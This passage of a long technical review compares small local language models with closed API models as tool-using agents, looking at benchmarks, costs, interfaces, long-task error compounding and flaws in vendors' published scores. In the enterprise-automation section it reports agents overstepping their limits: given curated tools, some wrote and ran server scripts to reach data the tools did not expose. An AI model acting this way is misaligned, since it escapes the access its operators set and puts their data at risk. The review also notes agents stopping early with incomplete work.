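Among the other models, single-call scores predicted chain scores poorly. Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, passed 93 per cent of the single-call runs but only 16 per cent of the chains. If a chain were just two single calls in a row, the model should have passed about 86 per cent of them (0.93 × 0.93). Qwen3.5 2B did better on chains (80 per cent) than on single calls (68 per cent).

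### Equivalence testing

An ordinary significance test looks for a difference between two models. If it finds none, the models may be equally good, or the test may have been too small to detect a difference. Equivalence testing avoids this problem. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, assumes that the true difference is at least that large, and claims equivalence only if the data rule this out.

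Karmakar and Chatterjee chose an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points, so one test has to rule out that Gemma is 10 or more points worse than GPT-5, and another that it is 10 or more points better. With a 5 per cent error rate for each test, this means checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and +10. Over all 30 tasks, the interval runs from −4.0 to +5.1, so the two models count as equivalent, as they also do on single calls.

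The results for the three middle tiers are inconclusive, because their 95 per cent intervals are 31 to 36 points wide. On branching tasks, for example, the measured difference was 2.2 points, but Gemma could be 13 points worse or almost 18 points better. The data do show differences at both ends of the scale, with Gemma ahead on tasks without tools and GPT-5 ahead on long planning.

Karmakar and Chatterjee also tested whether each of the 16 open models was at most 10 points worse than GPT-5 on each tier, correcting for the 96 comparisons. Five models met this standard on the tier without tools and three on the tier with single calls, but none met it on any harder tier.

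### How well the parity claim holds up

GPT-5's low score on the tier without tools comes from a single task, in which it had to summarise an incident and a program searched the summary for certain keywords. GPT-5 used other technical terms and failed all nine times. Karmakar and Chatterjee say the marking was fair because smaller models passed. But a model can pass by staying close to the wording of the source, so those passes don't show that GPT-5 left anything out. If all nine summaries had passed, GPT-5 would have scored 63.0 per cent overall against Gemma's 60.0. The interval would move to about −7 to +2, which is still within the margin.

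A more serious problem is that the intervals are calculated as if repeated runs were separate evidence. The models ran at temperature zero, which makes them choose the most probable token each time, so repeating a prompt usually gave the same result. Of the 96 open-model scores, 85 are multiples of 4 per cent, as we would expect if each of the 25 prompts in a tier passed or failed all five times. The 125 runs therefore contain little more information than 25 would. They may contain even less, since a model that fails a task in one wording will often fail it in another.

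In the comparison with GPT-5, each task has nine pairs of runs. If all nine always gave the same result, the correct interval would be three times as wide, from about −13 to +14, and the claim of equivalence would fail. The true width is somewhere between the original width and this one. More runs of the same 30 tasks would hardly narrow the interval, so a firmer answer needs more tasks.

The same problem affects the paper's model recommendations. Karmakar and Chatterjee count a model as reliable at a given level if the lower end of its 95 per cent interval is above that level. By this rule, a 4-billion-parameter model reaches 80 per cent reliability without tools, and a 3-billion-parameter model reaches it on single calls. They recommend Qwen3.5 2B as 70 per cent reliable for two-call chains because its interval runs from 73 to 86 per cent. With 25 independent prompts, the interval would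 run from about 64 to 96 per cent, and the model would no longer qualify.

The paper is inconsistent about whether any open model is reliable at 80 per cent on two-call chains. According to the text, none is, but according to one chart caption, a 32-billion-parameter model is. The full table of scores supports the text, since that model scored 72 per cent, with an interval of 64 to 80. The best open models, Ministral 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, scored 84 per cent, but their interval of 78 to 90 extends below 80. So does GPT-5's, which is 71 to 93 around a score of 82 per cent. On the three harder tiers, no open model is reliable even at 60 per cent.

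GPT-5 was also no longer a frontier model when the paper appeared in May 2026. OpenAI had released it in August 2025, and by April 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro was more than 8 points ahead of it on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Gemma 4 came out eight months after GPT-5, so even if the two are equally good at these tasks, the result is consistent with a capability lag of eight months or more.

### Equal totals, different failures

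Gemma and GPT-5 failed the long planning tasks in very different ways. The table gives the share of runs that ended in each outcome.

| Outcome | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 0% | 10% |
| Ran out of steps | 41% | 8% |
| Called an invented tool | 36% | 0% |
| Made some successful calls, then stopped early | 23% | 39% |
| Planned but made at most one call | 0% | 24% |
| Completed only part of the task | 0% | 18% |

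Gemma usually kept working until it ran out of steps or called a tool that didn't exist. GPT-5 never invented a tool, but it often stopped before finishing, with steps remaining. An owner would need different safeguards for each. A harness can reject an invented tool and show the model the list of real ones, which worked well for Jang and colleagues. A model that stops early may return a confident answer based on incomplete work, and the harness can detect this only if it has criteria for a finished task.

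Compression may have contributed to Gemma inventing tools. Ollama usually supplies models compressed to 4 bits, and the larger Gemma 4 model named more wrong tools at 4 bits in Jang and colleagues' tests.

Karmakar and Chatterjee tried several fixes, and none worked for every model:

- **An explicit instruction to submit.** On one long planning task, Ministral 3 8B made the right calls but then wrote its answer as text instead of using the submission tool. A sentence telling it that it must use that tool raised its passes from 0 of 5 to 5 of 5. The same sentence did nothing for Gemma, GPT-5 or two other models, because they failed before they had an answer to submit.
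- **Twice as many steps.** This raised GPT-5's passes on the same task from 1 of 9 to 4 of 9 but made no clear difference on the tier as a whole, since GPT-5 rarely used up its steps. Karmakar and Chatterjee did not try it on Gemma, which ran out of steps in 41 per cent of its runs. They expected it would only invent more tools.
- **Separate phases for planning, acting and submitting.** This made all four models they tested worse, by 5 points for Gemma and 33 for Ministral 3 8B. Ministral obeyed the instruction not to call tools while planning, then wrote an answer without ever starting to act.

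A prompt that works well with one local model may therefore have no effect on its replacement, or make it perform worse, so an owner who changes models has to test the prompts again.

### Size was a poor guide

The four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters passed 47.8 per cent of their runs on average, and the six larger ones passed 42.5 per cent. Ministral 3 14B scored lower than the 8-billion-parameter version on every tier, with 18.8 per cent overall compared with 55.2 per cent. Qwen3.5 2B scored higher overall than Qwen3 8B, gpt-oss-20B and Mistral Small 3.2. Nemotron 3 Nano, with 4 billion parameters, was the best open model at combining sources.

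Some of these results probably reflect software problems rather than ability. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect that Mistral Small collapsed on chains because its tool format didn't match the template that turns messages into its input. A similar problem might explain Ministral 3 14B's result, though they offer no cause for it. Without these two models, the larger group averages 49.7 per cent, only about 2 points above the smaller one. The age of a model also matters, since Qwen3.5 belongs to a newer generation than Qwen3. The tiny models did do worse, with the 0.27-billion-parameter one passing no runs and those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion passing about a third of theirs.

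### Cost per passed task

Karmakar and Chatterjee measured cost as follows:

cost per passed task = cost per run / share of runs passed

They valued time on a Mac Studio, a desktop computer, at $0.50 an hour. Gemma took 9.6 seconds per run, so each run cost $0.0013, or $0.0022 per passed task. GPT-5 cost $0.020 per run at OpenAI's list prices of April 2026, or $0.033 per passed task, about 15 times as much. With Gemma on a rented data-centre card at $2.50 an hour, GPT-5 cost only 3 times as much. This assumes the card runs Gemma at the same speed as the Mac, so it probably understates the saving.

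The Mac figure applies only if the owner keeps the machine busy. At 9.6 seconds per run, the Mac can complete 375 runs an hour. If the Mac costs $0.50 an hour whether it is working or idle, its cost per run equals GPT-5's at 25 runs an hour, and GPT-5 is cheaper below that. Most home users would do far fewer than 25 runs an hour, although someone who already owns the computer might reasonably count only the electricity.

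Cost per passed task also differs from the cost of getting a particular task done. Dividing by the pass rate makes sense if each retry has an independent chance of success, but at temperature zero a failed run usually fails again. The figures also exclude the work of noticing failures. Gemma never passed a long planning task, so its cost per passed task there has no finite value.

Gemma was also faster, at 16 seconds per passed task compared with 41 for GPT-5. Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning switched on, took 90.

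### Does reasoning help with tool calls?

Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning tokens, so researchers can test the effect of reasoning without changing the weights. In AgentFloor, reasoning made a clear difference only on two-call chains. Switching it off lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 9 points and the 14-billion-parameter model's by 12, but raised the 32-billion-parameter model's by 12. Karmakar and Chatterjee infer from the run records that the largest model could already build the chain without reasoning, and that its reasoning used up the output limit, so it stopped early. A run with a higher limit would test this.

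*Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (Taheri, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller Qwen3 models on single-turn questions from BFCL version 3. The table shows the percentage of correct calls at 16-bit precision, without and then with reasoning.

| Model | Non-live, average | Live, simple | Live, multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 62.3 → 76.4 | 50.0 → 66.2 | 29.1 → 52.2 |
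| Qwen3 1.7B | 82.8 → 82.8 | 66.6 → 75.9 | 53.1 → 68.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 91.9 → 94.1 | 78.6 → 90.3 | 73.8 → 81.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.8 → 94.2 | 73.6 → 87.9 | 78.6 → 80.4 |

Reasoning helped most with the smallest model and with user-contributed questions. The paper's summary shows even larger gains on live questions, from 22.9 to 57.7 per cent for the smallest model, but those averages mix 16-bit and 4-bit results. Two categories also make up half of each average, although, judging by the percentages, they contain only 40 questions in total.

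The results seem to conflict with AgentFloor, where reasoning barely affected single calls, probably because those calls are easier. They use eight tools with plain arguments, while users' own functions have awkward formats that a model may need to work out. An owner will probably find reasoning worth the wait when a small model has to fill in complicated arguments, and less so for simple lookups.

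Taheri and colleagues also claim that reasoning protects a model against the effects of quantisation. Most of their evidence comes from an error in the averages. Gemma 3 12B, which ran without reasoning, appears to fall from 91.3 per cent at 16 bits to 69.0 at 4 bits. But one of its four 4-bit results is missing, and the average comes to 69.0 only if that result is counted as zero. On the three categories with results at both precisions, the model scored 91.7 per cent at 16 bits and 92.0 at 4. The same error lowers the 4-bit averages of the two other Gemma models and of Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The only strong case left is Qwen3 0.6B, which fell from 62.3 to 16.8 per cent without reasoning but only from 76.4 to 69.2 with it.

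### The same model through different interfaces

Taheri and colleagues' main claim is that models call functions more accurately when they follow ordinary instructions than when they use their native format. They had a separate small model call the functions. It read a prompt listing them and replied with its calls as structured text. With this method, Qwen3 4B got 96.0 per cent of the simple non-live questions right, compared with 72.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 72.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in their native formats.

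Qwen3 4B was probably not much better than the API models at the task itself. It scored 75.3 per cent in its native format, which is close to their scores, and 76.1 with an ordinary function-calling prompt, so leaving the native format made almost no difference. The gain came with Taheri and colleagues' own prompt, which they had refined through repeated tests on the same leaderboard. The prompt includes, for example, an instruction to copy the format of the example values in a function's description. They did not give this prompt to the API models. On the other three types of non-live question, Qwen3 4B's scores with the three methods were within a point of each other.

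Other scores in the study also reflect the interface more than the model. OpenAI's o4-mini scored zero on all four sets of questions that need several calls at once, presumably because it had no way of making them in this set-up, and 68 to 85 per cent on the rest. Phi-4 Mini, using its native format, scored zero on three of the four types of non-live question, but it scored more than 75 per cent on each of those three with Taheri and colleagues' prompt.

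The choice of interface matters even more on real software. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 729 tasks in three business systems: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for software development and ERPNext for business administration. Most of the researchers work for ServiceNow. Each model attempted the tasks through three interfaces. With curated tools, it chose from a ready-made list of operations, such as creating an incident report. With a browser, it clicked and typed as a person would. With a terminal, it wrote commands that sent requests straight to the system's API. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

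| Model | Curated tools | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.4 | 25.0 | 46.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 31.9 | 34.8 | 54.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 68.9 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8 | 73.4 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2 | 79.9 | 78.7 |

Qwen 3.6 27B was 5 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro with curated tools, 23 behind with a terminal and 34 behind with a browser. The gap with curated tools was small mainly because those tools limited every model, so someone who tested only with them would wrongly conclude that the small model had nearly caught up. The curated set had no suitable tool for 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. For example, an agent that had to order an iPad found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing the order, so it filed a support ticket instead.

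The terminal's advantage comes mostly from its flexibility. Bechard and colleagues gave two Claude models a single tool that could send any request to the system's API, with no terminal or files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.5 per cent of the tasks this way, compared with 72.7 per cent with a terminal and 32.9 per cent with curated tools. The researchers did not run this test on the open models. Those models might benefit less, because a general tool requires the model to know or work out what each request should look like, and curated tools don't. In three of six comparisons, the open models did better with curated tools than with a browser.

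An owner can therefore gain more from changing the interface than from changing the model. Qwen with a terminal completed more tasks than any of the four API models did with curated tools. But with the same interface, the API models kept a clear lead. Gemma 4 31B, a larger version of the model that matched GPT-5 in AgentFloor, was 27 points behind GPT-5.4 when both used a terminal. GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5 and the tasks were more realistic, but the two studies don't establish how much each difference contributed to the gap. Most of the office tasks needed only a handful of requests to one system, so they were not especially long.

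The cost advantage was also much smaller than in AgentFloor. With a terminal, Qwen cost $0.058 per task and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.09, or about $0.11 and $0.12 per completed task after dividing by their success rates. These costs are based on token counts, so they reflect token prices rather than the cost of running Qwen on one's own computer.

The flexibility that makes a terminal effective also lets an agent do more damage, since it can send any request its account allows. Giving the agent only a short list of tools does not reliably limit its access either. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, an agent with curated tools used them to create a script and run it on the server, and so reached data that none of the tools exposed. Bechard and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the permissions of the agent's account, which apply to every request however the agent sends it.

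## Long tasks and developers' published scores

Few tasks in these controlled tests took more than a dozen steps, but an agent repairing a large program may need hundreds. Models that look equal on short tasks can differ greatly on long ones, because even a rare error becomes likely over enough steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing *t* steps is then

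success = *p*^*t*

A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time completes 67 per cent of 20-step tasks and 36 per cent of 50-step tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 82 and 61 per cent respectively. A test of 500 single steps would usually not distinguish the two models, even though the second completes 50-step tasks about 1.7 times as often.

The same formula gives the horizon *H*, the task length at which success falls to a chosen rate *s*:

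*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

With *s* at 50 per cent, the horizon is 34 steps for a model that gets 98 per cent of steps right, 69 steps at 99 per cent and 693 at 99.9 per cent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this result in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains on short tests can matter far more than they appear to.

Sinha and colleagues also tested small models on a long task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn gives one word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total. They ran Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion, with reasoning switched off. All except the two 4-billion-parameter models were almost perfect on the first turn. Within each family, the larger models stayed accurate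 for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

A constant error rate would have to exceed 4.5 per cent per turn to produce that result, so the models must have become less accurate as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. Even after a history with no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models were just as vulnerable to their own mistakes, but models that reasoned before answering were not. Qwen3.8 27B reasons by default and Muse Glimmer always does, so today's small models probably avoid much of this effect, though reasoning uses more tokens.

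### Recovery and clustered failures

Real agents can often repair their errors. When a program won't compile, for example, the agent gets an error message that it can act on. If a model gets 98 per cent of steps right and repairs three quarters of its errors, only 0.5 per cent of its steps leave an error unrepaired. Its chance of completing a 50-step task is then 78 per cent, compared with 36 per cent if it repaired none.

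Errors can also cluster in particular tasks. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on nine tasks out of ten but gets 20 per cent of the steps wrong on the tenth. It still gets 98 per cent of steps right on average, yet it completes 90 per cent of 50-step tasks. Retrying a failed task would hardly help this model, though it would help one whose errors were independent.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, therefore treats the formula as a useful baseline, not an established law. It describes studies in which coding agents' failures cluster at one stage of the work, or follow signs of trouble that a monitor could detect. In Vending-Bench, an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model lost track of the business in some runs and rarely recovered. These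 breakdowns were not clearly connected to the context window filling up. An agent that has done well several times may therefore still fail badly on the next run.

Harness designers divide work into steps to try to keep errors from accumulating. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task into the smallest possible steps and gives an agent one at a time. By the formula, an even chance of finishing a million steps requires fewer than 0.7 uncorrected errors per million. The paper assumes that the steps are already defined, but defining them is often the hard part of real work. *LEAD* (2026) also describes division as essential on long puzzles. It reports that models often fail there while carrying out a plan they already have, and that larger models make fewer errors per step but still accumulate them.

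*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) adds a separate audit to each stage of a task, so the agent doing the work doesn't also decide whether it has finished. This could catch an agent that stops too early, as GPT-5 did on AgentFloor's longest tasks. Such methods suit local models because an extra check takes time and electricity but adds no API fee.

### One success or every success

Developers often run each task several times and can count the results in two ways. Pass@*k* is the share of tasks a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts, and pass^*k* is the share it solves in all of them. If every attempt has an independent 60 per cent chance of success, pass@3 is 94 per cent and pass^3 is 22 per cent. If the model always solves the same 60 per cent of tasks and always fails the rest, both scores are 60 per cent.

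The right measure depends on whether the user can recognise a failure and undo it. A programmer with good tests can run an agent three times and keep whichever version passes, so pass@3 is relevant. Someone whose agent pays bills needs it to succeed every time.

Alibaba's Qwen team reports that Qwen3.8 27B has a pass@3 of 57.4 per cent and an average score of 56.9 on ClawEval-MM, a test of tool use with images. The average apparently includes partial credit, because the older Qwen3.6 27B has an average of 50.4 and a pass@3 of only 42.6, which would be impossible if only complete passes counted. The similarity between Qwen3.8 27B's two scores therefore doesn't establish that the model is very consistent, and neither score shows how many tasks it solved all three times.

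### Small and closed models on the same tests

Several developers have published scores on the same versions of four agent tests. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests tasks in a command-line terminal. MCP Atlas tests multi-step tool calls through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. OSWorld-Verified tests the use of a desktop computer, and DeepSWE v1.1 tests software engineering.

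The table takes its scores from Meta's and Qwen's model cards and from a press release by Poolside (2026), an American developer of coding models. *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026) reports the score for Inkling 2 Mini, which comes from Thinking Machines Lab. All scores are percentages, and none was measured independently for this comparison. A dash means that the source gives no score.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | MCP Atlas | OSWorld-Verified | DeepSWE v1.1 | Source of the scores |
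|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 43.4 | 54.2 | 58.5 | – | Competitor (Meta) |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 51.7 | 75.5 | 65.9 | – | Self-reported |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 60.7 | 62.5 | 75.6 | – | Competitor (Meta) |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 63.4 | – | 63.9 | 13.3 | Self-reported |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 73.0 | – | 84.3 | 42.2 | Self-reported |
| Inkling 2 Mini 26B | – | – | – | 48.2 | Self-reported |
| Laguna S 2.1 118B | 70.2 | – | – | 40.4 | Self-reported |
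| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 78.2 | – | 72.7 | – | Competitor (Qwen) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (closed) | 80.4 | – | – | 54.0 | Highest public score, per Poolside |
| GPT-5.6 Luna Max (closed) | 82.5 | – | – | 67.0 | Highest public score, per Poolside |

Terminal-Bench allows the best comparison between the small models, because Meta and Qwen both used versions of the Terminus harness. Their scores for Qwen3.6 27B differ by only 2.7 points. Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, scored 5 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. The same model scored 7 points lower than Claude Sonnet 5 and almost 10 lower than GPT-5.6 Luna Max, both available by July. Muse Glimmer and Gemma 4 were much further behind.

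On OSWorld-Verified, Qwen3.8 27B beat Opus 4.6 by 11.6 points. But Meta's score for Qwen3.6 27B is 11.7 points higher than the one Qwen published, so a difference in set-up can change a score by as much as this lead. The lead would be more reliable if Qwen had run both models in the same set-up, but Qwen does not state in its model card whether it did. Qwen3.8's gain over Qwen3.6 is 20 points by Qwen's figures, or 9 if Meta's figure for the older model is right.

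Muse Glimmer did best on MCP Atlas, scoring 13 points above Qwen3.6 27B and 21 above Gemma 4. Meta's table has no closed models and Qwen's leaves out the test, so these scores do not show how small models compare with closed ones at this kind of tool use.

DeepSWE separates models that look similar on Terminal-Bench. By Qwen's figures, Qwen3.8 27B beat Qwen3.6 27B by 10 points on Terminal-Bench and by 29 on DeepSWE. In Poolside's table, DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 64.0 on Terminal-Bench and 9.0 on DeepSWE. Errors compounding over longer tasks may explain part of this. If a DeepSWE task were as hard as 2.7 Terminal-Bench tasks in a row, Qwen3.8 would score about 43 per cent, close to its actual 42.2. But Qwen3.6 would then score 29 per cent, more than twice its actual score, so something else must have improved. Qwen ran both models on DeepSWE in Claude Code, Anthropic's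 coding harness, and says the newer model works better with popular harnesses, which may account for some of the gain.

Inkling 2 Mini's 48.2 per cent on DeepSWE is the highest score among the small models, but almost 19 points below GPT-5.6 Luna Max's. Thinking Machines says its model leads open models under 100 billion parameters on some coding tests. According to IT之家's *TML 发布循环 Transformer 模型 Inkling 2 Mini，多项表现在 100B 以内领先*, one of these tests has 51 tasks. A score near 50 per cent on 51 tasks has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, too wide to rank models of similar ability. The company acknowledges that its model is weaker than larger systems on some difficult reasoning and is not the best choice for long conversations with many simultaneous instructions.

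### The upper edge of local use

Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 has 118 billion parameters and uses 8 billion per token. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 59 GB, which is too much for any consumer graphics card but fits on a single DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop machine for AI work. In the table Poolside published with the model in July 2026, it scores below two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna Max. Sonnet 5 was ahead by 10 points on Terminal-Bench, 4 on SWE-bench Pro (a set of difficult software repairs) and 14 on DeepSWE. Luna Max was ahead by 12 on Terminal-Bench and 27 on DeepSWE.

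Poolside ran Laguna in its own harness and used the highest public score it could find for every other model. This avoids understating competitors' performance, but it compares combinations of model and harness that nobody has tested side by side.

A month later, Qwen published scores for Qwen3.8, a model less than a quarter of Laguna's size, that were 2 to 3 points higher on all three tests. This doesn't show that Qwen3.8 is better, because Meta's and Qwen's Terminal-Bench scores for the same model differ by about as much. But the results suggest that someone who buys a desktop machine to run a larger coding model may see little benefit over running a smaller one on a good graphics card.

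### Where independent results differ

The clearest disagreement is over the first Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines, which also developed Inkling 2 Mini. Thinking Machines reported 63.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Vals AI (2026), a company that evaluates models, ran the test three times and got 47.6 per cent. Both used the same temperature and reasoning effort, and a limit of about 256,000 tokens. Raschka notes that Thinking Machines used an internal harness, which is the main known difference between the two tests and may have raised its score by up to 16 points. A similar advantage would account for much of Inkling 2 Mini's lead over other small models on DeepSWE, though nobody has shown that it had one.

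For Muse Glimmer, independent tests mostly reveal weaknesses in areas that tool-calling scores don't cover. AI Central reports that Artificial Analysis, the company behind the index used in the lag estimates, gave it 953 points on GDPval-AA v2, a test of realistic office work with a human baseline of 1,000. On the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer the model's work to the baseline in 43 per cent of comparisons. Meta's card also lists the 953, along with 1,141 for Qwen3.6 27B. Judges would therefore be expected to prefer Qwen3.6 27B's office work to Muse Glimmer's three times out of four, even though Muse Glimmer leads on MCP Atlas.

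Artificial Analysis also measured an 82 per cent hallucination rate for Muse Glimmer, compared with 49 per cent for Qwen3.6 27B. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines to answer. The first Inkling, for example, answered 40 per cent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 63 per cent, so it got about 38 per cent wrong and declined about 22 per cent. AI Central concludes that Muse Glimmer is unsuitable for unsupervised work where errors have consequences. A model that so rarely declines questions it cannot answer correctly may also fail to use a search tool when it should.

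Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) links to a notice from 20 November that gives Inkling 2 Mini 20 points on the Intelligence Index. Gemma 4 31B scored 29 in July, and Qubrid, a hosting company, reports 52 for Qwen3.8 27B at maximum reasoning effort. But the index changed during the year. Artificial Analysis lists nine tests in version 5.0.1, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is two major versions later than the one developers quote. The change of index is a much more likely explanation for the 32-point gap between Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8 27B than a real difference between the models, since their coding scores are similar.

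The score of 20 therefore can't be compared with the 53 that Claude Fable 5.1 reached in September. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on the index in the same week as the Inkling 2 Mini notice, but we can't tell from a rank how many points separate the two models.

The notice also places Inkling 2 Mini on the "Pareto frontier for Intelligence vs. Active Parameters", meaning that no model that uses as few parameters per token scores higher. This is an achievement in efficiency, but it matters less to an owner limited by memory. The comparison may also overstate the efficiency of a looped model. Inkling 2 Mini has 3.4 billion active parameters but uses some of them three times, so it does as much computation per token as a model with 5.4 billion.

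### What weakens the published tables

SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of the older SWE-bench test, was long the standard measure of coding agents. The agent must fix a real bug in open-source software, and automatic tests check the result. Meta reports scores of 76.0 per cent for Muse Glimmer, 77.2 for Qwen3.6 27B and 66.6 for Gemma 4 31B.

*The Horizon Gap* collects the evidence against developers' published scores. Researchers who inspected successful repairs on the original SWE-bench found that in 33 per cent of cases the problem description or its comments already contained the solution. Another 31 per cent passed only because the tests were too weak to catch a wrong repair. Removing both kinds cut one leading system's score from 12.5 to 4.0 per cent. SWE-bench Verified was screened and should be cleaner, but its tests still miss some wrong repairs. Another study found evidence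 that frequently tested models had memorised parts of the Verified version, which is possible because the faults and their solutions are public.

On SWE-bench Pro, the same three models score 25 to 30 points lower. That test is harder by design, so the drop does not show how much of the older scores came from faults in the older test. Other families of tests also have faults. For example, a version of τ-bench counted empty responses as successes.

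Correcting a test can also make comparisons unfair. Qwen fixed faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro and says it retested every model except Claude Opus 4.6, for which it kept the officially reported score. The two scores behind Qwen's 8-point lead over Opus therefore come from different versions of the test, and probably from different harnesses. Qwen may not have retested Muse Glimmer either, because the score it gives, 51.2 per cent, is exactly Meta's own figure. The other seven Muse Glimmer scores in Qwen's tables also match Meta's to the decimal, so Qwen probably copied all eight.

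Developers also choose what to compare. Qwen's model card includes Opus 4.6 but none of the closed models released in the six months after it. Qwen3.8 trails Opus by 5 points on two outside coding tests, Terminal-Bench and NL2Repo-Bench, but leads by 15 on Qwen's private coding test. Poolside's press release names larger models that Laguna matches or beats, although its table also includes two rivals that beat Laguna on Terminal-Bench, Tencent's Hy3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max.

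Unequal token budgets also make comparisons unfair. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Inkling Small, a 276-billion-parameter model, averaged about 24,000 output tokens per task on its index, compared with 78,000 for GPT-5.4 mini at a high setting. According to Meta, Muse Glimmer with its draft model generates 50 tokens a second on an Apple M5 Max laptop chip and 233 on an RTX 5090 graphics card. At those speeds, 24,000 tokens would take 8 minutes on the M5 Max and 78,000 would take 26 minutes. On the RTX 5090, the same amounts would take under 2 minutes and almost 6 minutes.

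A user complains in *Bench maxed* that the scores in Qwen3.8's table depend on the model's highest reasoning setting. Qwen's card confirms that this setting is the default and advises leaving room for up to 262,144 reasoning tokens. Testing at the default isn't deceptive, but an owner who turns the setting down for speed should expect lower scores. Qwen also warns that less reasoning can lead to more failures and retries, so turning it down may not save much time.

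People who run a model locally can also lower its score by accident. Meta's example command for running Muse Glimmer reserves 131,072 tokens of context, but the software divides them among four simultaneous requests, so each gets 32,768 and is more likely to end without an answer. Meta advises reserving four times as much for tests.

### Which harness gives a fair comparison?

Standard tests often run every model in the same simple harness, with a terminal, a loop and a fixed number of tokens. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argue that this understates what models can do, because developers train them to work in richer software such as Claude Code or OpenCode. They give the example of benchmarks on which models apparently can't port an application to another programming language, even though Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, has been through such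 a port, with a million lines of changes. They would test each model in the harness that suits it best, with prompts written for it.

The case for a common harness is that it isolates the model, as in the controlled tests described earlier. A developer can also keep adjusting a private harness until the score on a particular test improves, and outsiders can't tell how much of the gain would carry over to other work.

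Even a shared harness can favor some models. Qwen ran most of its coding tests in Claude Code, which Anthropic built around its own models. A model trained on that harness's tools and message formats has an advantage over an equally capable one that was not. Richer harnesses could also help closed models more than open ones, so better testing could widen the measured gap. Brand thinks the best open models are closer to closed ones than the tests suggest, while Lambert thinks they are further behind.

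Researchers who want to know what a model's training achieved need a common harness, while someone choosing a local agent needs a score for the model in the harness they will use, at a precision that fits in their machine's memory. Running each model in both a common harness and its preferred one would show how much the harness affects the score. The 16-point difference for Inkling suggests that this effect can be larger than the gap between Qwen3.8 and the closed models on Terminal-Bench.

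### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times people on a set of tasks and then finds a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *LongHorizon-Harness* summarises METR's results as showing that this horizon doubled about every seven months for advanced agents, and more recently about every four. The model cards and press release used for the table of scores give no METR horizon for any small model.

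Researchers can't convert the benchmark scores into horizons unless they know how long people take on each task. The original papers for SWE-bench and OSWorld don't report this, according to *The Horizon Gap*. The survey also questions whether the time people need for a tidy benchmark task is a good guide to messier work.

Thinking Machines has published a time horizon that is easy to confuse with METR's. It measures how long a problem a research version of Inkling 2 Mini could solve without writing out any reasoning. *20 ГБ и ноутбук* reports that raising the number of passes through the looped layers from one to three lengthened this horizon from 16 to 37 seconds. The result shows that looping lets the model do more work internally, but it is weak evidence of how long the model can work as an agent, when it can write out its reasoning and call tools.

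Even a proper horizon would need careful reading, because a 50 per cent success rate is too low for most unsupervised work. If errors were independent and equally likely at every moment, a model that completed one-hour tasks 50 per cent of the time would complete 19-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time and 52-second tasks 99 per cent of the time.

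## Reports from people and organisations using local models

Reports from users can show that a small model does useful work with the memory, time and patience available in a particular home or business, which benchmark scores cannot establish. They do not show how often such models succeed, because people write about the tasks they chose to try, and those who gave up quickly seldom write at all. Few users run the same jobs on an API model for comparison. One research group did this on a working system, so its study deserves more weight than the rest.

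### A home-automation agent, call by call

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) studies Wactorz, an open-source program for controlling a building in ordinary language. Wactorz works through Home Assistant, a widely used platform that connects lights, locks, sensors and other devices. A single request can trigger several calls to a language model, some much harder than others. The researchers tested each kind of call separately, using 280 cases based on a real household and a real office. In some cases, the request was for a device that only the other building had, and the right response was to do nothing.

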